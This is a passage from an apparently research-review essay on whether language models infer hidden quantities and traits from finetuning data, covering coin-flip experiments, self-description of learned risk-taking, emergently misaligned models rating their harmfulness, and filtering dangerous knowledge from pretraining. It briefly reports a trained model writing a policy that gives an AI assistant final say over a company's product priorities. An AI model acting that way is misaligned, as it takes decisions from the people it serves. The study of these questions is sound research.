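Each training row pushes *v* by (*y* − *q*)*u*ⱼ, up to a constant step size, where *y* is 1 if the first output appeared and 0 otherwise, and *q* is the probability the model gave that output. Training starts from *v* = 0, where *q* is 0.5 and each row pushes with strength 0.5. Suppose KLS lands heads 80 times in 100. In the phrasing that prints "H" or "T", the net push is (80 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.5)*u*ⱼ = 30*u*ⱼ, which equals 30*c* + 30*n*ⱼ. In the phrasing that prints "Yes" for tails, the net push is −30*u*ⱼ, which equals 30*c* − 30*n*ⱼ because *s*ⱼ is −1.

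Both phrasings push *v* in the same direction along *c*. Over all fifteen, the pushes along *c* add up to 450, while the phrasing-specific pushes go in fifteen different directions, so their combined length is only 30√15, or about 116. For a fair coin, the pushes along *c* cancel.

The pushes shrink as the predictions improve and stop when *q* matches the coin's frequency. At that point the log-odds for heads are ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, in every phrasing, and 15/16 of this comes from the shared direction. The model would give heads a probability of 0.79 in a sixteenth phrasing that it could already read but had never seen with KLS, or 0.69 if the coin's bias were 0.7. So the direction of *v* can represent "lands heads", and its length along *c* can represent how often the coin does so.

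All of this depends on pretraining having left the model with the shared direction *c*. Without it, each phrasing would push only along its own *n*ⱼ, and training would produce the table of separate frequencies. A weak *c* gives a result in between. For example, if the phrasing-specific vectors are four times as long as *c*, the model still fits all fifteen phrasings perfectly, but the shared part supplies only 15/31 of the log-odds and the new phrasing gets a probability of 0.66. Two models could therefore have the same training error and generalise very differently, as Evans's reply suggests.

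Real finetuning differs from this picture in at least one way, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't stop at 0.8. And even if the length of a vector sets the model's predictions correctly, the layers that produce `heads = 0.8` in a program would also have to respond correctly to that length, and nothing in the training rows trains them to do so.

Parities would be harder to learn this way. Until the model has learned something about the other variables in a sum, the training updates for any one variable have no consistent direction. Training examples that reduce to a single variable could provide the first consistent updates. Nobody has looked inside a finetuned model to see whether this happens.

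### Why gradient descent prefers a shared solution

The training loss can't by itself explain why a model would use one number for each coin, since sixty separate frequencies reach the same minimum. Evans makes a similar point about models that behaved badly on ordinary prompts after finetuning on insecure code. The loss on the code examples neither penalises nor rewards such broad generalisation, so the preference has to come from what the model already contains or from how gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches a solution. Researchers call the second kind of preference implicit bias.

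*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies implicit bias in a task with facts and implications. For some people, the training text includes both, such as "Alice lives in Paris" and "Alice speaks French". For others, such as Raul, it includes only the fact that they live in Paris. The question is whether the model will conclude that Raul speaks French.

One experiment used a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Two of its matrices, *W*_O and *W*_V, determine what the head copies to the output, and only their product affects the predictions. The model solved the task when gradient descent adjusted the two matrices separately. It failed when a single matrix replaced their product, even though this version could represent the same solutions.

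A much smaller example shows why this matters. Write 1 for each association in the training text and *x* for the missing one:

| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | *x* |

Gradient descent tends towards solutions that fit the data with small weights. If it adjusts the table directly, "small" means a small sum of squares, which here is 3 + *x*². That sum is smallest when *x* = 0, so the model infers nothing about Raul's language.

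If the table is instead a product of two matrices, keeping both of them small amounts to keeping the table's nuclear norm small. This is the sum of its singular values, which measure how strongly the table acts along each of its independent directions. For this table the nuclear norm is

√(3 + *x*² + 2|*x* − 1|).

It is √5, about 2.24, at *x* = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at *x* = 1. The two rows are then identical, so a single pattern describes the whole table, and Raul speaks French.

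Huang and colleagues prove that whether their one-layer model generalises depends only on the proportion of people who appear with both the fact and the implication. They also point out that the mechanism works the same way whether or not the implication is true. If everyone in the training text who lives in Paris also happens to code in Java, the model will infer that Raul, who lives in Paris, codes in Java.

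The researchers tested for this in five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models learned five facts about invented people, and a fifth of the people also appeared with the matching implications. For everyone else, they ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model gave them, with 0 as the best rank. When each pair was a real city and its language, the correct answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. With invented pairings, such as sports and music, the results were worse for every model but often still good.

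Some models barely learned the invented links, however. A model that ranked the five possible languages above all other answers, but in random order, would get an average rank of 2. When each city was paired with the wrong language, Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.19, but Mistral-7B averaged 2.10 and Qwen-2-7B 4.55. The models' existing knowledge evidently made a large difference, as Byrnes would expect. But Gemma would not have learned to link Paris with Japanese, for example, during pretraining, so finetuning can also create a new link between two concepts, which the model then applies to people who appeared with only one of them.

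LoRA also trains a product of two matrices, so the same implicit bias might help explain why Gemma's rank-64 additions collapsed onto almost a single line. This is only a conjecture, because Huang's theory concerns a one-layer model trained from scratch, while Gemma has dozens of layers and Wang and colleagues trained it with Adam, which rescales each weight's updates.

The coins also differ from Raul's case, where Alice's row links living in Paris to speaking French. In the coin experiment, the "biased or fair" column is empty for all four coins. A preference for a small nuclear norm fills an empty column with zeros, so the finetuning rows and implicit bias together still give no reason to call KLS biased. The missing examples would have to come from pretraining, in texts that describe other coins as biased and also report how they landed.

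## Whether the model can say what it has learned

A model could use what it has learned about the coin KLS to predict the next flip, state the coin's probability of heads, or act on that probability, for example by betting. An ideal observer would use the same number for all three. After 1,200 heads in 1,500 flips, it would give heads a probability of 0.8 on the next flip, answer "0.8" when asked for the bias, and stake 75 on heads instead of 25 because 0.8 is more than 0.5. If it had miscounted and arrived at 0.9, it would both predict and state 0.9.

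Finetuning on coin flips rewards a language model only for its predictions, so its statements about the coin's bias may not rely on the same estimate. If its predictions and statements disagree, that is evidence about how the model stores what it has learned, but it isn't conclusive. A bet requires only the direction of the bias, so a model with a vague estimate can bet correctly and still fail to give a number. A model may also use one good estimate for both and put it into words badly.

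A model's predictions and its statements about what it has learned can both be close to the truth without depending on each other, because the same training data shaped both. Their errors are more revealing, because if both come from one estimate, they should be wrong in the same way. The 2024 coin experiment allowed this comparison, since the models' predictions overshot the coins' true biases, but the results were inconclusive.

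### Predicting without stating, and the reverse

Some models can't describe evidence that they use in their predictions, even when it is in the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B records of 64 coin flips, varied the proportion of heads, and measured how far the model's answers moved with it. A slope of 1 means an answer follows the proportion fully, and 0 means it doesn't change with it. The model's probability of heads on the next flip had a slope of 0.74, but its estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses had a slope of only 0.02. When the prompt gave a source's report of the probability instead of any flips, the next-flip probability hardly moved, with a slope of 0.01, while the estimate followed the report.

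Language models don't always show this split. Estimates from the larger Qwen3.8-27B followed the record with a slope of 0.97. Qwen3-8B reached 0.96 when it first counted the heads in writing, so it had trouble turning the flips into a number.

Jang, Kim and Lee found the opposite failure in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026). They told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 trials. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30, but the prompt contained those figures. Survey questions were a better test, because the model had to supply the distribution of Americans' answers itself. When it described the distribution in a single response, an average of 22% of the answers would have had to change to match the real survey. When it simulated a hundred respondents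 one at a time, the figure was 46%.

Jang and colleagues link this failure to the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. In the OLMo-2 models, the average distance from the requested distribution rose at every stage of that training, from 0.24 to 0.44. A chat model's choices can therefore fail to reflect what it has learned.

### Were the functions wrong in the same way?

In all of these experiments except the survey test, the prompts contained the information the model needed. For information learned in finetuning, the closest test used the hidden functions. In the online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, a reader asked whether a model that had learned a function wrongly would make matching mistakes when predicting outputs and writing the definition.

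As a first answer, Treutlein calculated a correlation of 0.16 between accuracy on inputs outside the training range and accuracy at writing definitions, over all pairings of a finetuned model with a function. Accuracy on those inputs therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variation in accuracy at writing definitions. This is weak evidence against both tasks relying on a shared estimate of the function, because a model could know the right function and still make mistakes on unfamiliar numbers. To Treutlein, the wrong predictions in the plots often looked more like noise or miscalculation than like a wrong coefficient.

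Treutlein then looked more closely at one model's version of 1.75*x*. The model scored 82% outside the training range, and its predictions went wrong mainly for inputs below −100. He compared the model's predictions with the definitions it had written, and found that the predictions fitted 1.75*x* much better. For an input of 40, the true function gives 70, but one of the model's definitions, *x* × 3.5, gives 140. If one wrong coefficient had produced both the predictions and the definitions, the predictions should have fitted the model's own definitions better.

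So this model seems to have had a fairly good way of getting from an input to an output, and a much worse way of getting from the function's name to a formula. But Treutlein examined only one case in this detail, and some of the model's replies were blanks or memory addresses. The model could also have given such muddled replies if it used the same estimate of the function for both tasks but was very unreliable at putting that estimate into words.

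### Models that call themselves risk-takers

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could describe themselves, rather than a named coin or function. The researchers finetuned some models to always choose a risky option over a safe one, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain reward, and others to always choose the safe option. Wang and colleagues point out that no label told the models which option was risky. When asked about themselves, with none of the choices in the prompt, the models could describe their new tendencies with significant accuracy.

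Training some models to seek risk and others to avoid it is a useful control. If thousands of examples about gambles made any model more likely to talk about risk, the cautious models would have called themselves risk-takers too. The models can't be repeating their training text either, because none of it describes them as risk-seeking. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) concludes that two explanations remain. The model may have some access to its own tendency, or training it to take risks may also have trained it to describe itself as a risk-taker.

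*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* later replicated the effect. After Gemma-2-9B learned to take risks, the researchers classed all of its answers about itself on the test set as self-aware. The share was 82–85% for a model that had learned to write insecure code. For a model that had learned to make the other player in a game say a particular word, it was 56–72%, depending on the word and the training method.

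The questions about risk were fairly easy, however. One was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A model that has learned to take the riskier of two options can answer "risk" by picking the riskier option again. Another question asked for a rating from 0 to 100, with 100 for completely risk-seeking. In the example above, the risky option also has the larger reward, so a model that had only learned to pick large numbers would give itself a high rating. A third question told the model that it had learned a particular way of choosing between lotteries and asked what it was. This is harder to answer correctly by accident, although the general push towards risk that Wang and colleagues found in Gemma's activations could produce the right answer to all three.

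The replication gives no figure for the models before finetuning, but one of its experiments provides a rough substitute. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B on risky choices and on insecure code, then swapped the steering vectors. With the vector from insecure code, only 10–11% of the answers to the risk questions counted as self-aware, compared with 92–100% for the vectors from risky choices. So not every altered model gives the "right" answers to these questions. The vectors for the two tasks also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which is evidence against a general faculty of self-description that finetuning switches on.

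Models' ratings of their own harmfulness show a similar result. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on data that makes a model broadly harmful, then on data that reverses the change. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original model and the repaired versions rated themselves. The ratings followed the model's current behaviour rather than rising with each round of finetuning. But a model that writes hostile text might call itself harmful for the same reason it writes other hostile things, so the rating could be another instance of the behaviour rather than a report on it.

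All of these traits have familiar names, and the model chooses among only a few possible descriptions. A person could guess "risk-seeking" correctly half the time, but would be much less likely to guess exact preferences correctly.

### Stating preferences as numbers

Plunkett and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of a hundred characters. Macbeth always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five weights, drawn at random from −100 to 100, for attributes such as ceiling height. The character took the option *o* with the higher total

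Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*o*ᵢ,

where *o*ᵢ is the option's normalised value on attribute *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight. The training set had 50 choices for each character and never mentioned the weights. Since the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers had the finetuned models make 50 new choices for each character and used these to estimate the weights the models were applying. The estimated weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the intended ones for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate prompts that didn't include those choices, the models reported how heavily they were weighing each attribute. These reports had correlations of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini with the estimated weights. The original models' answers to the same questions had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with those weights, so common sense about condos explains very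 little of the finetuned models' accuracy.

This is much stronger evidence than a model's calling itself a risk-taker, because no ready-made concept contains five random numbers for Macbeth's taste in condos. The models evidently learned to state something that no training row stated. Whether the reports came from the same weights as the choices is harder to tell. Both could reflect the intended weights by separate routes, and the two possibilities predict different correlations between GPT-4o's reports and the intended weights:

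- reports derived from the weights in use: 0.54 × 0.84 ≈ 0.45
- choices and reports learned separately: 0.54 / 0.84 ≈ 0.64

This is another form of the test of shared mistakes. If the model had wrongly learned that Macbeth likes high ceilings, a report based on the weights it uses would repeat the error. The calculation is approximate, because fifty choices give a noisy estimate of five weights.

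Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report more accurately by showing them correct reports for 50 of the characters. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two groups. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The new examples contained nothing about the characters in the test, so the models must already have had information about those characters' preferences that their earlier reports left out. The training also improved reports about characters that had never appeared in finetuning, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o.

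The researchers avoid calling this introspection, since finetuning on choices might produce accurate reports without the model "looking inward". *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes models' untrained reports of their learned behaviour as unreliable and trains an added set of weights to improve them. It also leaves open whether the result is introspection in the strict sense.

### Rewarding agreement between flips and stated biases

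Plunkett and colleagues needed the intended weights to train models to give better reports. Pres and colleagues developed Self-CTRL, a method that needs no correct answers because it rewards a model when its statements agree with its own behaviour. They tested it on a hundred named coins with biases between 0.1 and 0.9.

The researchers prompted the model, Llama-3.1-8B, for either a string of 100 flips of a named coin or a short Python function that returns the coin's probabilities of heads and tails. The initial finetuning used both formats for 50 coins and only strings of flips for another 50. The researchers used 40 of the string-only coins for the later training and held out the other 10, chosen to be evenly spaced across the range of biases.

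After this finetuning, the model could state the biases of the 50 coins that had appeared in both formats, but did badly on the others. Then came the training for agreement. The model wrote ten candidate functions for one of the 40 coins and, in response to a separate prompt, a string of flips. If the string contained *h* heads and *t* tails, a function stating a probability *p* received the score

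φ = [*h* ln *p* + *t* ln(1 − *p*)] / (*h* + *t*).

This is the negative cross-entropy per flip, which is highest when *p* equals the share of heads in the string. Training made the functions with above-average scores more likely. The reward did not use the true biases. The researchers also penalised the model for drifting away from strings of flips it had written beforehand, so that its statements would move towards its behaviour and not the other way round.

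They measured the results with

*R*² = 1 − Σ(stated − target)² / Σ(target − average target)².

A value of 1 means every stated bias is exactly right, 0 means the answers are no better than giving the average bias for every coin, and a negative value means they are worse than that. The target is either the true bias or the share of heads in the model's own flips. For comparison, the researchers trained another model on both formats for all 90 coins they had not held out.

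| Coins and target | *R*² before | *R*² after | Model trained on both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 practised coins, own flips | −0.23 | 0.65 | – |
| 40 practised coins, true bias | −0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 10 held-out coins, own flips | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 10 held-out coins, true bias | – | 0.63 | 0.69 |

On the held-out coins, training for agreement worked about as well as giving the model 40 more correct answers. The stated biases were still rough. For ten coins spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, an *R*² of 0.63 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.16, compared with 0.26 for answering 0.5 every time. With errors that large, a model can tell whether a coin favours heads or tails, but can't reliably tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8.

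Despite the negative values, the model's stated biases may have carried some information about those coins beforehand. If the stated biases had the same mean and spread as the targets, *R*² would equal 2*r* − 1, where *r* is the correlation, so a value of −0.23 would correspond to a correlation of nearly 0.4. The results also come from a single training run, and ten coins is a very small sample. Before the training for agreement, the practised and held-out coins had received the same treatment, yet their scores against the model's own flips were −0.23 and 0.24. The even spacing of the held-out coins explains some of that gap, and the rest is presumably chance.

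### Inference from the flips, or translation between formats?

In the 2024 coin experiment, no training row stated any coin's bias, whereas here the model had examples from 50 coins of how strings of flips correspond to stated probabilities. The evidence was also less scattered. A single string of 100 flips from a 0.8 coin usually has between 72 and 88 heads, so one training text reveals the bias almost as well as a summary would.

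The model could have memorised the answers for the 40 practised coins one at a time. The reward indicated which of ten numbers best fitted a coin's flips, so repeated attempts could teach the model to attach a number to each name. Memorisation can't explain the results on the held-out coins, which were never used in the training for agreement. It doesn't fit the results on the practised coins very well either. The comparison model, which had seen the correct numbers, showed the gap expected from memorisation, scoring 1.00 on the practised coins and only 0.62 to 0.69 on the held-out ones. After Self-CTRL, the model scored nearly the same on both groups.

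Therefore, the initial finetuning had probably given the model some internal quantity for each coin that determined how often it wrote "H", and Self-CTRL later improved its ability to turn that quantity into a number. If so, the model inferred the biases from the flips before it received any reward for agreement, and Self-CTRL taught it to report them. This ability could carry over to the held-out coins only if the model represents the biases of different coins in a similar way, rather than as an unrelated entry for each coin and format.

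The scores can't show whether the model's statements share the errors in its flips. The flips were already close to the true biases, so there were few errors to share, and *R*² on the held-out coins was almost the same whether the statements were compared with the flips or with the true biases.

Coins are also unusually well suited to this kind of training, because every probability the model states implies a definite frequency of heads. Pres and colleagues also trained models to describe which requests they refuse, and in that case a statement could match the model's behaviour but reveal little about it. When asked how it handles requests about human control over AI, one trained model listed things it would refuse, such as giving instructions for hacking credit card systems. It then wrote a policy that gave an AI assistant the final say over a company's product priorities, which its statement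 had not ruled out.

A more direct test with the coins would be to finetune the model on new strings for one held-out coin, with a different bias and no stated probabilities, and then ask for that coin's bias again. If the stated bias changed along with the model's flips, both would depend on the same stored quantity. If only the flips changed, the model would be storing the bias separately for producing flips and for stating the number.

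## Inferring identities, traits and missing facts from less artificial text

The coin, city and function datasets each contain thousands of similar rows built around one kind of hidden quantity. Ordinary text is messier. A person's replies, vocabulary and favourite teams all reveal something about who they are, but each could have many other causes. Experiments with invented chatbots, old bird names and sports teams are somewhat closer to ordinary text, and their results are less tidy.

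### Which chatbot wrote these replies?

The abduction experiment by Imran and colleagues included two invented chatbots besides the German-speaking Pangolin. Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of all three. They then showed each model up to ten replies in one chatbot's style in its prompt, and asked the model what it was called and how it behaved.

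With no replies in the prompt, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more German replies, it called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and Axolotl, the next most common name, less than 1% of the time. The odds of it answering Pangolin therefore rose from about 1 to 1 to at least 5 to 1. An ideal observer who knew that one of the three chatbots had written the replies would be almost certain it was Pangolin after a single German sentence, since neither of the others could have written it. GPT-4o could also give a name from outside the experiment, so what it learned about its own identity in earlier training may partly explain why it answered Pangolin less often than the ideal observer would.

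The models did poorly on the other chatbots. GPT-4o called itself Axolotl less often after seeing replies full of words that begin with vowels than it did before seeing any. There was no good evidence that GPT-4o mini inferred any of the names. Both models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

Imran and colleagues suggest two ways the model could produce the name "Pangolin" from German replies. It might first form the description "replies in German" and then recall which chatbot fits it. Or finetuning might have given the name and the description similar internal representations, so that German text activates both. Only the first mechanism would let the model identify which chatbot could *not* have written the replies, or determine whether its own name is that of an amphibian. The experiment didn't include such questions.

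The pattern of successes looks more like association. German text is closely tied to the word "German", which appeared beside "Pangolin" in the finetuning data, whereas no single word is tied as closely to wrong answers or to initial vowels. Imran and colleagues point out that "Pangolin" can also take fewer tokens to write than the other names, but that wouldn't explain why GPT-4o described Pangolin's behaviour more often too. A good control would be a fourth chatbot whose descriptions mention German just as often but say that it translates German questions into English. If the model still named Pangolin when given German replies, the word "German" alone couldn't be the reason.

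In a second experiment, the researchers also put the replies into training. They finetuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which the share of words beginning with a vowel rose from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. A copy that had already learned the descriptions reached an average of about 50% after four rounds, while a copy that hadn't took seven. Knowing about Axolotl seems to have made its behaviour easier to learn. But the slower copy had received no earlier finetuning, and the descriptions had also taught the faster one to write shorter replies. Finetuning the slower copy on descriptions of other chatbots would have made the comparison fairer.

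During the first five rounds, the model called itself Axolotl more often than at the start, but from the sixth round it did so less often, even though the replies it was learning from were by then almost entirely Axolotl-like. An ideal observer would have become more certain with every round. Imran and colleagues think the model may have been forgetting the earlier descriptions.

### Old bird names and favourite teams

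Finetuning on a narrow subject can also change how a model behaves in general. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) cites a case from Betley and colleagues (2025) in which a model trained to give bird names from the 19th century also acted in other ways as if it came from that century.

Two hypotheses explain such training text equally well. The speaker may live in the 19th century, or may be a modern person who happens to use old names for birds. Both hypotheses make the bird names equally probable, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and, by Bayes' rule, more bird names would not change the odds between them. The model's preference for the first hypothesis must therefore come from elsewhere, most likely from pretraining, where old bird names mostly occur in old books.

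It is therefore hard to tell whether the model inferred a hidden cause or followed an association. A well-read person guessing the speaker's century would rely on the same association. One way to distinguish these explanations might be to include a few training rows that mention something impossible in the 19th century, such as a jet aircraft. An ideal observer would abandon the 19th-century hypothesis almost at once, while a model that had only learned the general style of old text would probably just sound slightly less old-fashioned.

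Terry's own experiment used a much weaker association. He finetuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, on answers to one question, "What's your favorite sports team?" He trained one copy on 99 teams from the American South and another on 98 from coastal states. He expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. To test this, he had each model rate its agreement with nine political positions on a scale from 0 to 9 and recorded the probability it assigned to each rating.

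Both finetuned models changed, but in much the same way. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single rating for eight of the nine questions, while the finetuned models spread theirs far more widely. Both often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, as 0, where the original model gave 5. Both supported the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, more than the original model did, but they also supported abortion, usually a liberal one.

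Terry was right to train two opposite models, because if he had trained only the Southern one, its support for gun rights might have been mistaken for an inference from geography to politics. In the experiments on self-described risk, by contrast, models with opposite training described themselves in opposite ways.

An ideal observer wouldn't have expected a large effect either. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of Southern fans and 40% of coastal fans are conservative. A long list of Southern teams can make the observer certain of the speaker's region, but that only raises the probability that the speaker is conservative to 60%, and more teams won't raise it further. The observer would still expect the two models to differ slightly in the predicted direction. Terry's models instead both shifted far in the same direction, which no inference about region can explain.

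He suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions of any kind, since the original model usually denied having any. They had also become less coherent. When he asked them to explain their more extreme ratings, they sometimes defended the number and sometimes retracted it. One explanation of a 9 for abortion read "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Training a third model to name favourite colours would show how much of the change was related to sport.

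All nine questions were about politics, so it isn't clear where the inference failed. The models may not have inferred a region from the list of teams, or they may have inferred one without connecting it to politics. Asking them where they lived would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

### The same text, different conclusions

If a model draws broad conclusions from narrow text by weighing evidence, models with nearly the same background knowledge should draw nearly the same conclusions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they do. It applied the same finetuning to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of pretraining. The finetuning used the functions and cities tasks, as well as the insecure code that can make a model misbehave more broadly. The results varied erratically from one checkpoint to another,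 and the same insecure code made some checkpoints more harmful and others slightly safer.

Neighbouring checkpoints were trained on almost the same text, so an ideal observer's prior would hardly differ between them. The study conjectures that the internal representations needed for generalisation can suddenly break during pretraining and later recover. This conjecture fits Byrnes's account, in which finetuning attaches something new to a concept the model already has. It also makes any result from a single model less reliable.

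Other details of training also affect how widely a persona spreads. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the spread of a trained persona often has a simple quantitative relationship to how well the model learned the narrow task. But the strength of the relationship depended on which layers the finetuning changed, even though that choice adds no evidence. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an earlier round of finetuning on the model's default persona made the effects of later, narrower training spread more widely.

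The bird-name result is still real, but these points suggest that a trait spreads partly because of how a particular model organises its concepts, and that the same text could lead another model to a different conclusion.

### Can a model rebuild a deleted fact?

The 2024 experiments grew out of a worry that developers might censor every explicit statement of a dangerous fact in a model's training text and still leave hints, for example in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. *Connecting the Dots* presents its hidden city as an analogy, in which the city's identity represents the dangerous fact and the distances represent the hints.

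The experiment shows that a model may still be able to state a fact after every explicit statement of it has been deleted from the training data. But GPT-3.5 had already learned Paris's location, country and food in pretraining, and lacked only the link between Paris and "City 50337". Someone who deletes a dangerous fact is trying to remove the equivalent of Paris itself. If finetuning mostly works by selecting a concept the model already has, the experiment is weak evidence of what happens when the concept is missing.

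The function x + 883 is a better analogy because the model had to put the answer together from familiar parts. A deleted fact might likewise be a new combination of things the model has already learned, and the toy results probably support this version of the worry best.

The hints would also be far sparser in practice. Each hidden city accounted for a fifth of the finetuning rows, always under the same code name, and the distances were enough to identify it. If 5,000 documents of 500 tokens each contained hints about a deleted fact, they would make up one token in 220,000 of a 550-billion-token pretraining collection. The documents might use different names for the same thing, and together they might still leave several possibilities open.

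Treutlein and colleagues shared some of these doubts. They thought models from 2024 were unlikely to show the ability in cases that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning, but they did not test this on realistic data. Realistic text could make the task harder because so much of it is irrelevant, or easier because pretraining text is more varied than their finetuning data.

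Some hints reveal a fact only when combined. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, using facts about individuals, such as when someone was born and who their closest friend is. Their models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but failed to combine them without writing out the steps. Including combined facts in pretraining helped the models answer new questions about the same individuals, but never about individuals whose facts had only appeared separately. If that holds more widely, a model would struggle to combine two hints about something if its training text never combines facts about it.

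Models trained only on old text offer a natural test of whether a model can infer missing facts, because their training data excludes everything discovered later. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a knowledge cutoff of 1913. No model could deduce most later events from earlier newspapers, but some later discoveries explain observations that were already in print. For example, astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newtonian predictions, and Einstein explained the difference in 1915. Asking TypewriterLM for that explanation would be a very demanding test. Luo and colleagues instead built a benchmark of 2,344 historical events to check the model's competence and whether its knowledge stops at the cutoff.

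*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned later, so a current model can't simply be told to stand in for one trained only on old text. Even a model trained from scratch on old text can pick up later facts by accident, because modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserts them. The builders of Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1930, used older scanning methods for this reason. A correct answer about a later discovery would therefore be weak evidence that the model inferred it until someone had ruled out a leak.

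### What data filtering leaves behind

Developers and researchers have begun to filter whole subjects out of pretraining, which provides evidence on a larger scale. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing text on biology that could have harmful uses. Their stronger filter deleted every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions that required judging each possible answer separately. They should have done better if they had rebuilt much of the missing knowledge from the remaining 92%.

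O'Brien and colleagues dropped the multiple-choice questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. On the original set, with four options per question, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a filtered model could seem to have recovered facts when it had only learned to spot the likely option.

They also tried adding deliberately false documents on the missing subject, hoping to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further. To their surprise, finetuning on these documents often raised the models' scores. They suspect that biology-like text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests. But one set of documents contained real papers with subtle alterations, which may have left many true details in place. The scores alone can't rule out that the models learned from those details.

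In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and removed either single tokens or whole documents. Their largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

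The filtering became more effective as the models grew. We would expect it to have become less effective if larger models had been getting better at inferring medicine from the remaining text. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in still larger models, which might learn a subject from the few samples the filter misses.

One of their comparisons bears on the worry about hints. In some models, they left the medical words in the text but did not train the model to predict them. They cite *Connecting the Dots* as one reason to think that a model might still learn from words it only reads. When they later finetuned the models on medical text, those that had read the words needed roughly a quarter as much text to catch up with an unfiltered model as those that had seen only placeholders. Reading the words evidently helped, but the models may have learned only which words belong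 together, rather than any medical facts.

A simple classifier using the filtered models' activations could separate medical from non-medical words almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's, but it struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models had mainly learned to distinguish words they had been trained on from words they hadn't. The remaining text was enough to identify which words were medical, but apparently not to reconstruct much of the missing medical knowledge.

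A model can still learn a subject fairly easily from explicit text after that subject has been filtered out of its training data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pushed a one-billion-parameter model away from medical text during pretraining. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, it then needed more than 20 times as much medical training text as a model whose data had only been filtered. But relearning from medical articles is a different task from inferring their contents from hints.

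These studies are weaker evidence against reconstruction than their chance-level scores suggest, because filtering out a whole subject also removes most of the hints. The original worry was that a model could reconstruct a single deleted fact from hints left in the data. A closer test would train one model with the fact and its hints, one with only the hints, and one with neither. Even then, researchers would have to search for explicit statements of the fact that the filter had missed, because small leftovers can teach a model a good deal. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up basic French from snippets inside English documents.

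For now, the evidence for broad inference is better for traits than for precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues propose a related distinction to explain why filtering seems to work for scientific knowledge but not for toxic language. They suggest that a model can behave offensively without any precise knowledge, while a technical fact comes from a few documents. A 19th-century manner is closer to offensive behavior in this respect. A few old bird names can elicit it because the model has already learned the rest of it in pretraining.

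Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using a missing fact that someone supplies. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A model that can search for documents could gather hints as well as answers, then combine them in its written reasoning. Rathi and Radford expect advanced models to need a good deal of written reasoning to work on a subject missing from their training data, and developers could monitor that reasoning.

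## When the coin flips are in the prompt: do models update as probability theory requires?

When a model searches for documents, its evidence ends up in the prompt, where researchers can measure the effect of each piece. They can show the model ten coin flips, record the probability it gives to heads, then add an eleventh flip and see how much that probability changes. At each step, the correct probability is the ideal observer's prediction. Most of these experiments ask only about the coin's next flips, which is easier than answering the range of questions that GPT-3.5 failed in 2024 with up to 200 examples in its prompt.

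### Flips move models more than statements do

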